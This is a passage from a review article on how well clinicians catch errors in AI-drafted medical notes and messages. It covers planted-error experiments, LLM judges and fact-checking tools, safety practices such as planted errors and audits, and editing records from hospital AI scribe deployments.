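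These results are consistent with a catch rate of one-third. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time. If the doctor accepts everything the model writes, her accuracy rises by 20 points, but her catch rate is zero. An average gain shows that the advice was mostly good and that people mostly took it, but not what they did when the advice was bad, so a deployer can't use such a gain as evidence of effective human oversight.

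### Planted errors and invented patients

Four of Biro's 18 drafts (22%) were flawed, as were half of the recommendations in Qazi's treatment group. Errors are probably rarer in practice. The oncologists saw a risk of severe harm or death in about 8% of their assessments, and the rate may be lower with a newer model. Research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would therefore miss a larger share of errors in practice than in these experiments. Realistic error rates are hard to use in an experiment because each reviewer would have to read many more drafts. To show each physician four flawed drafts, Biro and colleagues would have needed 100 drafts per physician at an error rate of 4%, and 400 at 1%.

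Other differences make reviewers likely to miss more errors in a study than at work. A physician in a study doesn't know the patient. A doctor who was actually treating the child with ketoacidosis might have remembered a diabetes diagnosis, opened the record or asked a nurse to call the parents. Volunteers also have less reason to be careful, because missing a blood clot in a simulation doesn't kill anyone. But people who know that researchers are watching may check more thoroughly than they would at the end of a long clinic. These effects may not cancel out, so the catch rate in a working hospital could be well above or below one-third.

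The samples are too small to show precisely how often physicians miss errors. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Recruiting more physicians would solve only part of the problem, because the errors are also a sample. Biro's catch rate is based on just four errors chosen by the researchers, and subtler or more obvious ones could have produced a very different rate.

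Simulations also end when the doctor presses "send", before anyone else can notice the error. Fifteen of the 20 physicians let the stomach-virus advice through, but we can't learn from a simulation how many families would have stayed at home after receiving it.

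## Tests of ways to make checking work better

Physicians who miss two-thirds of flawed drafts might miss fewer if software pointed out possible errors. Researchers have tried colour-coded warnings, second models that search drafts for faults, and software that compares each statement with the patient's record. Several of these tools find errors that people miss. It is less certain that they improve the signed text, because few experiments track what reviewers do after a warning.

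### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi's group measured in an earlier trial how much wrong ChatGPT advice lowers physicians' scores, and has since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two signals.

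The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same figure for every case. Below it, a traffic light rated the recommendation for that case. To set the light, software averaged the confidence ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. For example, if the test accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

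The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Syfrah's *NCT07328815* (2026), a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 18 points for the best final diagnosis and at most one for each plausible alternative, correct finding or suitable next step. The gain therefore probably means more physicians got the final diagnosis right. Wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 percentage points in the earlier trial, so the signals might recover about half of such a loss, though the interval allows anything from a tenth to nearly all of it.

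The trial can't separate the effects of the two signals, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. They should work differently, because the accuracy figure never changes and so can only make a doctor more sceptical of every recommendation, including the three sound ones. Only the light can show which case to look at again. A trial with four groups (no signal, the figure, the light, and both) would show whether a hospital needs to pay for the extra models.

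The planted errors may also have been easier for the light to catch than real ones would be in a clinic, because the researchers wrote them and the rating models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, one of the three raters is the model that made it, and the other two may well make it too, since models often agree on wrong answers. A hospital would also need to know how often the light turns red for good advice, because doctors will learn to ignore it if that happens daily.

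### Judges that overlook what is missing

An LLM judge can read every draft before the doctor does, at a cost of cents. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges work on clinical notes. The paper is by the team from the evaluation company Composo that counted errors in three commercial scribes.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. For each pair, a model listed the facts in a consultation's transcript, and the researchers used the list to correct a note of that consultation. They then made a copy with a single error by removing a fact or by adding or altering a statement. When they tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of attempts failed, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally.

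The main measure is how often a judge rates the flawed note below its error-free version, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Eight versions of a simple judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

A hospital has no error-free version of a note to compare it with, so the practical test is whether a judge flags a flawed note when shown only that note. The version that caught the most notes with omissions flagged 42% of them, but also 32% of the clean notes. Judges are better at finding wrong statements, but they still miss many. On a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the wrong statements, one of the better versions flagged 51% of the flawed texts and 10% of the correct ones.

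According to Fox and colleagues, the gap exists because the judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to compare. The physicians in Biro's experiment showed no such gap.

Changing the judge's prompt or repeating the question helped little or not at all. The prompt for Composo's production judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line left the judge no better at spotting omissions (0.505, compared with 0.518 before), and telling it to report them raised the score only to 0.556. Asking the same question eight times helped a little. Software that rewrote the prompt automatically produced improvements that disappeared on new consultations.

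### Listing the facts first

What did help was changing the task. Instead of asking whether anything is missing, Fox and colleagues had software ask a long series of small questions, each about a fact that the note should contain. The more elaborate version works as follows:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
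3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step, turning verdicts on individual facts into a decision about the whole note, affects how many notes with omissions are caught. In one test, a rule based on the share of facts present caught only 7.6% of them, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same rate of false alarms.

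The cheaper version puts the listing and checking into one prompt. The model can reason before it scores the note out of 10, and the software flags any note that scores below 10. This version costs about $0.05 a call, compared with $0.45 a note for the elaborate version.

To work out what a flag is worth, suppose that 15% of notes contain an omission, which is close to what the team's census of commercial scribes found. In 1,000 notes, 150 have an omission and 850 don't. The single prompt flags 36.9% of the 150, which is 55 notes, and 6.2% of the 850, which is 53. About half of the flags are therefore right. In general, if a share π of notes has an omission, and the software flags a share d of those and a share f of the others, the share of flags that are right is

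πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Flags that are right, if 15% of notes have an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open question, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 19% |
| A checklist of about 25 items per consultation | 67.7% | 50.9% | 19% |
| Facts listed and checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 62% |
| Facts listed and checked in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 51% |

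A doctor who picked notes at random would find an omission in 15% of them, so the flags in the first two rows are nearly worthless. Those in the last two are worth following up. But the single prompt fails to flag 95 of the 150 omissions among the 892 notes. An unflagged note still has an 11% chance of containing an omission, only slightly below the 15% before the check. A doctor who skims notes because they have no flag would do worse than she would without the software.

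These figures look somewhat better for dangerous omissions. The single prompt flagged 59% of the notes that lacked a critical fact, and the separate steps flagged 40%. But the separate steps produce a more useful flag, since it names the missing fact and quotes the transcript. A reviewer can resolve "Check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" in seconds, but has to reread the whole note to act on a score of 9 out of 10. A checker that only looks for missing facts overlooks most fabrications, because adding an invented statement to a note doesn't make any fact go missing. A hospital using the separate steps would therefore need another judge for false statements, whereas the single prompt handled both.

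Both methods raised many more false alarms on real drafts. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85% of those with a verified omission and 44% of those without any verified error. At 15% prevalence, three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Real notes leave out many things, whereas the test notes had been made nearly complete. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that did not meet the census's strict criteria. With a new threshold set for these notes, the prompt flagged 32% of the first group and 5% of the second, so about half of its flags would again be right at the same prevalence. A hospital would have to set its own threshold, using notes that someone has already checked, and reset it after changing its scribe.

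Both methods rarely or never caught an omission when the fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where the next doctor may not look for it.

A judge can also be good at finding documents that contain errors without reliably identifying the errors themselves. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a judge checked 52 summaries of mental-health records and reported 262 errors, but human annotators upheld only 39, leaving more than four false alarms per summary. The judge and the annotators still mostly agreed on which summaries contained errors and which had the most. Such a judge would be more useful for deciding which summaries need a careful second reading than for identifying what to change.

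### What clinicians do with flags

All of these figures describe software working alone. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed clinicians flags and compared the results with unaided review.

CARE marks a summary without rewriting it. A judge rates every summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the software shows the sentence in red if its average rating is at or below a threshold. It also rates every source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it. Source sentences that seem important and may be missing from the summary appear in blue.

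The thresholds come from a method called conformal risk control, which turns a tolerated failure rate into a rule for flagging. Suppose there are n summaries with known errors, and R is the share in which a hallucinated sentence escapes flagging. CARE uses the threshold with the fewest flags for which

(nR + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 summaries and α set to 0.15, at most 14 may contain an unflagged hallucination, since (14 + 1)/100 = 0.15. If new summaries resemble the old ones, the chance that one contains an unflagged hallucination is at most 15% on average. A similar procedure limits the average share of a document's omissions that go unflagged.

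That guarantee is useful, but it applies only to the "known errors", which GPT-5 identified. In 46 documents that clinicians labelled independently, CARE flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated, which is reassuring. The 15% is also a lot for a discharge summary used to prescribe drugs. A hospital could choose a lower figure, but CARE would then flag more sentences, and it already flags too many in long records. To meet the omission target on one set of hospital discharge summaries, CARE had to highlight 236 of the 359 sentences in an average source, and a doctor who read them all would lose most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

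Three clinicians, all co-authors, then completed 75 reviews, about half with CARE's flags. They highlighted important content that the summary had left out and edited the summary.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

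The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% overstates the improvement, because an omission counts as found once CARE has flagged it, even if the clinician ignores the flag. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose by about 10 points, which could be chance (p = 0.08).

The edited summaries did not improve more with flags. According to GPT-5's rescoring of 70 summaries, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. The flags on hallucinations didn't clearly help either. Clinicians corrected 51% of the hallucinated sentences that CARE flagged and 58% of those it didn't.

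False alarms are one likely reason. Each review came with about 25 omission flags, and only 17.7% were right by GPT-5's standard, so the clinician had to sort through roughly 20 wrong flags to find four or five right ones. The clinicians' own highlights were no more precise. The task may also have hidden a benefit, because both groups had to search for missing content before they edited, which a doctor signing a note at the end of a clinic doesn't normally do. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and had little use for annotations. With three readers, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement.

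In one example from the study's materials, CARE flagged 6 of the 33 sentences in the summary of a heart failure consultation. Two of the six were unsupported. One of these described the nurse reviewing the patient's medications and explaining how to take them, but the doctor had said only that the nurse would come in. The other four were false alarms, including the correct statement that the doctor was adding carvedilol. CARE also highlighted 6 of the 38 turns in the conversation. These included both real omissions, one of which was that the patient had no vision problems. A reviewer could check six sentences and six turns quickly, but this was a short consultation and nothing CARE flagged was likely to hurt anyone.

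### Links to the source and checks against the record

To check one sentence of an AI summary, a doctor may have to search years of notes. NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, now links every fact in its AI summaries to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. It added the links after a study in which attending physicians found more inaccuracies in drafts that started with AI. The links make sense because people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify, and explanations from the AI don't reliably help, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

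How many more errors doctors catch when a summary links to its evidence is still an open question. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a non-medical user study on summaries of many documents. Every participant had these links, and only the layout varied. People were more accurate and reported less workload when the documents were arranged on a canvas than in a list. This suggests that how evidence is displayed matters, but the study can't show what the links themselves contribute, because everyone had them.

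A link can't mark an omission, because there is no sentence to attach it to. A link can also be wrong. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from documents and asked a language model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved all 40 cells the researchers had filled by swapping rows or columns, and gave page numbers for them. It cited pages for two of four random passages the researchers had inserted. A reader who sees a page number but doesn't open the page is worse off than one who sees no page number, because the statement looks verified.

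A safer design shows the passage itself. In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a diabetes screening system that displays its report above the patient's records, which come from the hospital database without passing through a model. In a demonstration, they altered a report to say that a patient's blood sugar was rising. The system displayed this claim beside the recorded trend, which was stable, and asked the physician to accept or override the warning. It never changes the report. But the panel folds away when every check passes, and a reviewer could easily take that to mean they don't need to look.

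Software can also follow the links itself. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits a summary into simple statements, searches the patient's record for the most relevant facts, and labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, the summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had intubated a patient, but VeriFact found notes showing that they had intubated him for a procedure. A doctor reading only the summary would be unlikely to notice the error, since both reasons are plausible.

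Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label each of 13,290 statements about 100 patients. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, and HLTH (2026) gives 93.2% for the later published version. The clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%, and Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician.

That conclusion doesn't follow from these two figures, because two people who each make occasional mistakes agree less often than either is right. If each clinician labelled 94% of statements correctly, with independent errors and only two possible labels, two clinicians would agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of statements. That is almost exactly the observed figure, yet each clinician would be more accurate than VeriFact. Most of the statements behind the average were also plainly supported. Where at least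 one clinician had chosen "not supported", agreement among the clinicians fell to about a third, so it is unclear what the right answer was for the statements that matter most.

The strongest argument for automated checking is that it saves time. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling statements, or about 2.4 minutes per person on each statement. At that pace, checking a 30-statement summary by hand takes 73 minutes, and hospitals are unlikely to pay for that on every discharge. A doctor who spends five minutes on the statements that VeriFact flags will probably catch more errors than one who spends five minutes skimming the whole summary. But HLTH notes that VeriFact treats the patient's record as correct, and the record can be wrong or incomplete. If last year's note lists an allergy the patient doesn't have and the summary repeats it, VeriFact will confirm the error.

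A checker can use fixed rules instead of a language model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) used such rules to check numbers, dates, negations and logical consistency. On 3,786 statements, the rules reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. Rules are easier to audit and less likely to share a language model's blind spots, but they are better suited to catching a wrong dose than a wrong reason for intubation.

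### Practices from other safety work

Hospitals, airports and laboratories had ways of checking people's work long before language models existed. Most of these methods are easy to copy, but there is little evidence that they work on AI drafts.

**Writing one's own answer first.** A doctor who commits to a diagnosis or a few key facts before opening the draft has something independent to compare it with. Studies of language models have asked physicians to diagnose a case, then see the model's suggestions and try again, but these studies had no comparison group that saw the suggestions first. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of medical images. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists who were misled by wrong suggestions saw each suggestion while judging the image. Sánchez notes that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the supposed AI seem credible.

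People who answer before seeing an AI's output may still defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw an AI's output. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others simply trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. Still, a supervisor can see a changed answer and ask about it, whereas nobody can tell what a doctor who merely approves a draft would have written.

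**Double reading.** A second reader helps only if the two miss different errors, which was seldom true of the nurses' double-checks in the first section. In the CARE study, three clinicians working without flags found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions in AI-written summaries. If the second and third read the same summaries and missed omissions independently, together they would find 70% (1 − 0.37 × 0.80), no more than the first clinician alone. Three people are too few to generalise from, but a hospital should probably find out who its good reviewers are before paying for second ones. When two readers disagree about unsupported statements as often as the clinicians who labelled the VeriFact data did, a third person also has to spend time settling the disputes.

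**Checklists.** The 25-item checklist in the table was for a judge, and it flagged half of the clean notes. Checklists seem to be untested for human reviewers of AI drafts. A useful one would be much shorter and cover the errors that auditors find: allergies, drugs and doses, examinations that never took place, and plans recorded as completed. It should require the doctor to state the answer ("What is he allergic to?") instead of ticking a box ("Allergies checked?"), since she can tick a box without thinking about the patient.

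**Planted errors.** Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A hospital could similarly plant errors in AI-written drafts, provided that the software removes each one before the note enters the record, whether or not the doctor finds it. Biro's experiment shows that planted errors can measure how well reviewers check AI text, but it was a single session. In continuing use, a hospital would need 100 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. With one planted error per 50 drafts, a doctor who signs 20 drafts a day would take 250 working days to see them all, while a department of 25 such doctors would take ten. The test is therefore better suited to measuring a department, or a change in software, than to grading individuals. Planted errors also make errors more common, which might keep reviewers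 readier to report one.

The choice of planted error matters too. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study outside medicine, every annotator had to pass a check with a very prominent hallucination. Experts later examined a sample of the passages annotators had marked as wrong and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that annotators marked things they couldn't quickly find in a long source. An obvious planted error identifies people who aren't reading at all, but not those who read and can't find the evidence.

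**Sample audits.** Auditing a random sample of signed notes can reveal errors that both the software and the doctor missed. If 1% of signed notes contain a serious error, a perfect audit of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the pace of the VeriFact clinicians, one reader would need about 365 hours to check 300 notes of 30 statements each, though checking a scribe's note against a short transcript is quicker than checking a summary against a long record. Auditors can save time by reading every flagged note and a random tenth of the others, then counting each error found in that tenth ten times. Skipping the unflagged notes would make the software look much better than it is. As earlier sections described, researchers have used audits extensively to measure AI text, but an audit happens too late to help a patient who has already received the wrong prescription.

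### One note, step by step

To see how these parts might fit together, suppose the draft note for the patient with stomach pain in the first section contains the two small errors described there ("15 pack-year history" and "frequently") and also leaves out his penicillin allergy.

As the patient leaves, before the draft appears on her screen, the doctor spends half a minute writing down what the note must include: penicillin allergy, ibuprofen stopped, stomach-protecting drug started, *H. pylori* test ordered. This step hasn't been tested on AI notes, but it is quick, and it is the only step that doesn't depend on the recording.

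The AI scribe's prompt requires an entry for allergies, even if the entry is "not stated". A separate model lists the facts in the transcript without access to the draft, and a judge model checks whether the draft includes each one. It flags the missing penicillin allergy and quotes the patient's words. Another judge model checks the draft for unsupported statements and marks "15 pack-year" and "frequently". Each flag appears beside the relevant lines of the transcript, so the doctor can see at once that the patient smoked for about fifteen years and never said how much.

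The clinician resolves each flag by correcting the draft or rejecting the flag, and the software records her choice. CARE's developers didn't log this, so they can't tell whether clinicians disagreed with the flags or ignored them. She then compares the draft with her own short list and reads the medication and plan sections in full, even if they have no flags. If part of the transcript looks wrong, she plays that part of the recording.

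Nobody has tested this whole sequence, but a rough calculation shows how much its benefit depends on the doctor's response to the flags. In the benchmark, the single prompt flagged 59% of omissions of critical facts. Suppose that the doctor acts on 90% of correct flags and finds half of the unflagged omissions, about the share that CARE's clinicians found unaided. She catches 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 74%, compared with 50% without software. If the flags make her relax so that she finds only a fifth of the unflagged omissions, the total falls to 61%. If she also ignores half of the correct flags, it falls to 38%, which is less than she would catch without software.

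To find out which of these kinds of doctors it has, a hospital can plant occasional errors in drafts, some where the judges will flag them and some where they won't, and compare how often doctors catch each kind. It can also send a random sample of signed notes to a second clinician, who reads the transcript and writes down the important facts before opening the note.

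## Records from deployed medical systems: what reviewers change before they sign

Hospitals that use AI drafts often have software that keeps both the draft and the text that the clinician signed or sent. These records show more directly than experiments how carefully clinicians check drafts at work. Researchers have compared tens of thousands of these pairs to see how much clinicians change and in which kinds of statement. The comparisons rarely show whether the signed text was correct, because hardly anyone has checked it against what happened in the visit.

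### The UC Davis pilot

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They looked for omissions, hallucinations (statements about things nobody had discussed) and "accidental inclusions" (things somebody said that the draft misattributed or should have left out). They also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected.

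The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. Taylor and colleagues describe 94.7% of the drafts as free from significant errors, meaning no error scored 4 or 5, but only 68% raised no concerns. The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. One draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

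If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a serious error (95% confidence interval roughly 260 to 620). The rating form probably made the physicians more careful than usual, but this estimate includes only errors they noticed, so a draft with an overlooked wrong dose would have been rated as clean.

The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

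The amount of editing is a poor guide to how many errors a draft contained, since correcting a wrong dose may mean changing one word in 500. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists reported no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated, but they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data, presumably to match the way their specialty writes.

### Unedited notes

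When a physician signs a draft without changing it, the draft may have been correct or the physician may not have read it. The UC Davis physicians left 143 notes (15%) unchanged. They could have read every note carefully and still done so, since 68% of the rated drafts raised no concerns, or they could have signed those 143 without reading them.

An audit of the unedited notes could help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose that a share e of all drafts contains an error that a careful reader would correct, and that physicians signed a share u of the unedited notes without reading them. The unread notes should contain errors about as often as drafts in general, while notes that a careful reader left alone should contain none. The share of unedited notes with an error is then

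u × e.

With e at 32%, as in the pilot, about 46 of the 143 notes should contain errors if physicians read none of them, and none should if physicians read them all carefully. If auditors found errors in 23, that would suggest half went unread. This estimate is rough. A physician who reads a note but misses the error also leaves it unchanged, so u actually measures how many unedited notes had no effective check. Physicians may also skip reading mainly after simple visits, whose drafts contain fewer errors, which would make u too low.

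Software logs could also record how long the draft was open and whether the physician scrolled to the end. Three seconds would be too short for a careful reading, but a draft could stay open for three minutes without being read carefully. A run of unedited notes is stronger evidence of careless review than a single one. If 68% of drafts need no correction and errors occur independently, a physician who reads carefully should leave 20 drafts in a row unchanged less than once in every 2,000 runs of 20.

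A few clinicians seem to accept every draft unchanged. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 draft sections at UC Irvine Health with their final versions. Of the 207 clinicians with more than ten sections each, 175 edited moderately, 28 edited heavily, and 4 made no measurable change to any section. Specialty did not clearly explain the differences. Because the researchers measured edits by counting lay and clinical terms, they could have missed a corrected number.

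### What clinicians edit and why

Much of the editing is shortening. At UC Irvine, clinicians cut the number of lay terms by 28% and the number of clinical terms by 29%. To find out what else they changed, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) read 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians for *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*. They divided the changes into 713 edit units, each made up of the sentences around a change, and labelled each unit with one or more subjects.

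| Subject of the edit | Edit units | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and laboratory orders | 285 | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 216 | 30.3% |
| Medication | 195 | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 185 | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 135 | 18.9% |
| Social context | 127 | 17.8% |
| Name, age and other personal details | 63 | 8.8% |
| Lay or technical wording | 51 | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 32 | 4.5% |
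| Degree of certainty | 29 | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 22 | 3.1% |

Clinicians clearly do more than polish the prose, but these counts include all edits, and not every edit corrects an error. Changing "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg" corrects a potentially important mistake about an epilepsy drug, while changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" may only add a detail. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the counts exclude every note signed unchanged.

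Clinicians make few edits to how certain a note sounds, but those edits are important. They changed "due to" to "likely due to", and one replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians, most of them frequent users of the AI scribe. One said that the draft presents a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician says aloud that the tests are meant to confirm it.

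Others described drafts that mixed up people. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. Seventeen of the 30 clinicians said they edited to keep the record accurate, while 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements and 26 mentioned professional style or easier reading. Interviewees may not mention their most important reason, but the answers help explain why clinicians may heavily edit a draft that has few errors.

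Some errors are hard to miss. Dutch-speaking cardiologists report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that their scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described past cancer treatment, which is more dangerous because it reads like a real instruction. Clinicians can only describe the errors they noticed, so interviews and first-hand accounts probably overrepresent absurd errors.

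### Which draft replies clinicians use

A clinician who ignores a poor AI-drafted reply to a patient and writes her own is also reviewing the draft. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied 1,570 drafts at Stanford Health Care, of which clinicians used 132 and discarded the rest. An LLM judge found an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. If clinicians had picked 132 drafts at random, the judge would have found about 86 errors in them instead of 36.

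Clinicians seem to have rejected drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong name or an incomplete answer. Some subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used. Those drafts failed to direct the patient to more urgent care 1.1 percentage points more often, and omitted advice about when to seek help 0.4 points more often. This fits the experiment in which most physicians missed an overlooked blood clot, but the evidence is very weak. Among 132 drafts, 1.1 points is one or two messages. The judge also assessed the drafts, not the final replies, so clinicians may have added the missing warnings before sending.

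The judge itself was unreliable. Chen and colleagues had a physician review 100 drafts, deliberately including many that the software had flagged. The physician found errors in 57. A basic guardrail flagged 43. An improved version, which also saw similar past messages with clinicians' replies, flagged 36. The improved version was still better at naming specific errors. It matched 59 of the physician's 102 labels and added 75 that the physician had not given, while the basic version matched 30 and added 102 others.

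The physician also found faulty clinical reasoning in more drafts than the improved guardrail did (54 versus 36) and poor communication in fewer (16 versus 32). Since Chen and colleagues used this guardrail to compare used and discarded drafts, the figure of 0.27 may include many complaints about style and miss some of the reasoning errors that matter most. However, the study had only one physician, and a second might have disagreed with the first.

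### The Dartmouth estimate of editing work

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) study 146,000 patient-portal conversations in which clinicians wrote the replies. They used most of the conversations to train models, then had models draft replies to a few hundred test messages. They estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn each draft into a clinician's reply. The hospital system did not use the models for live messages, but Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* misleadingly says the conversations came from a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

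The best models would have saved an estimated 25% to 26% of the editing, compared with 24% if another clinician's reply had been used as the draft. Much of the mismatch between drafts and final replies therefore comes from clinicians answering the same message in different ways, so not every edit should be treated as a correction.

Small models without special instructions asked about symptoms in only 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians, which looks like a safety problem. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

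### Time saved and time spent checking

Time savings are the best-documented result of using AI scribes. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time. Resident physicians saved the most, 94 minutes, but they are still in training and have the least experience in checking the drafts.

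Part of the time saved could come from less careful reading. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports on 79 clinicians at a Hawaiian medical group. Among frequent users, time in notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, while the average note grew to 6,121 characters, or about 1,000 words. Reading 1,000 words at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes over four minutes, which leaves less than a minute and a half for all corrections and additions. Clinicians may reasonably skip parts of a note, such as lists that the software copied from earlier records, so the figures don't prove careless review.

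No study here timed the checking of notes separately. Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, for which they sent observers into clinics in Singapore. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation for nine experienced users. The 4.5 minutes included waiting for the draft, reading it, editing it and copying it into the record, but the observers did not time each step.

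Clinicians' own estimates are a poor substitute for measurement. The share of clinicians who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 32% before the Hawaiian pilot to 8% afterwards. In the software's logs, however, frequent users' after-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day, which could be due to chance. The same clinicians rated 86.6% of 494 notes as accurate and said 21.1% needed no edits. Nobody else checked those ratings, and people who misjudge their working hours may also misjudge accuracy.

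AI-drafted replies to patient messages seem to shift clinicians' work from writing to reading. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live deployment in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a similar trade-off at a hospital that does not work in English. Clinicians there used 58% of the drafts as a template and wrote faster when they did, but longer reading cancelled the gain. Neither deployment saved time overall, though the extra reading may include some of the checking that makes the drafts safe.

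### The few studies that check finished notes

Raka and colleagues found no study that measured whether the notes trainees sign are accurate. There is little more evidence for clinicians in general. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians completed discharge notes from a model's drafts. Researchers who audited the 50 drafts found six omissions and one fabrication, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, but the least experienced left it in.

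Hospitals need results like this, but a single error can't establish a catch rate. With five catches in six attempts, the true rate for that error could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The omissions were probably minor, since physicians writing by hand left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes.

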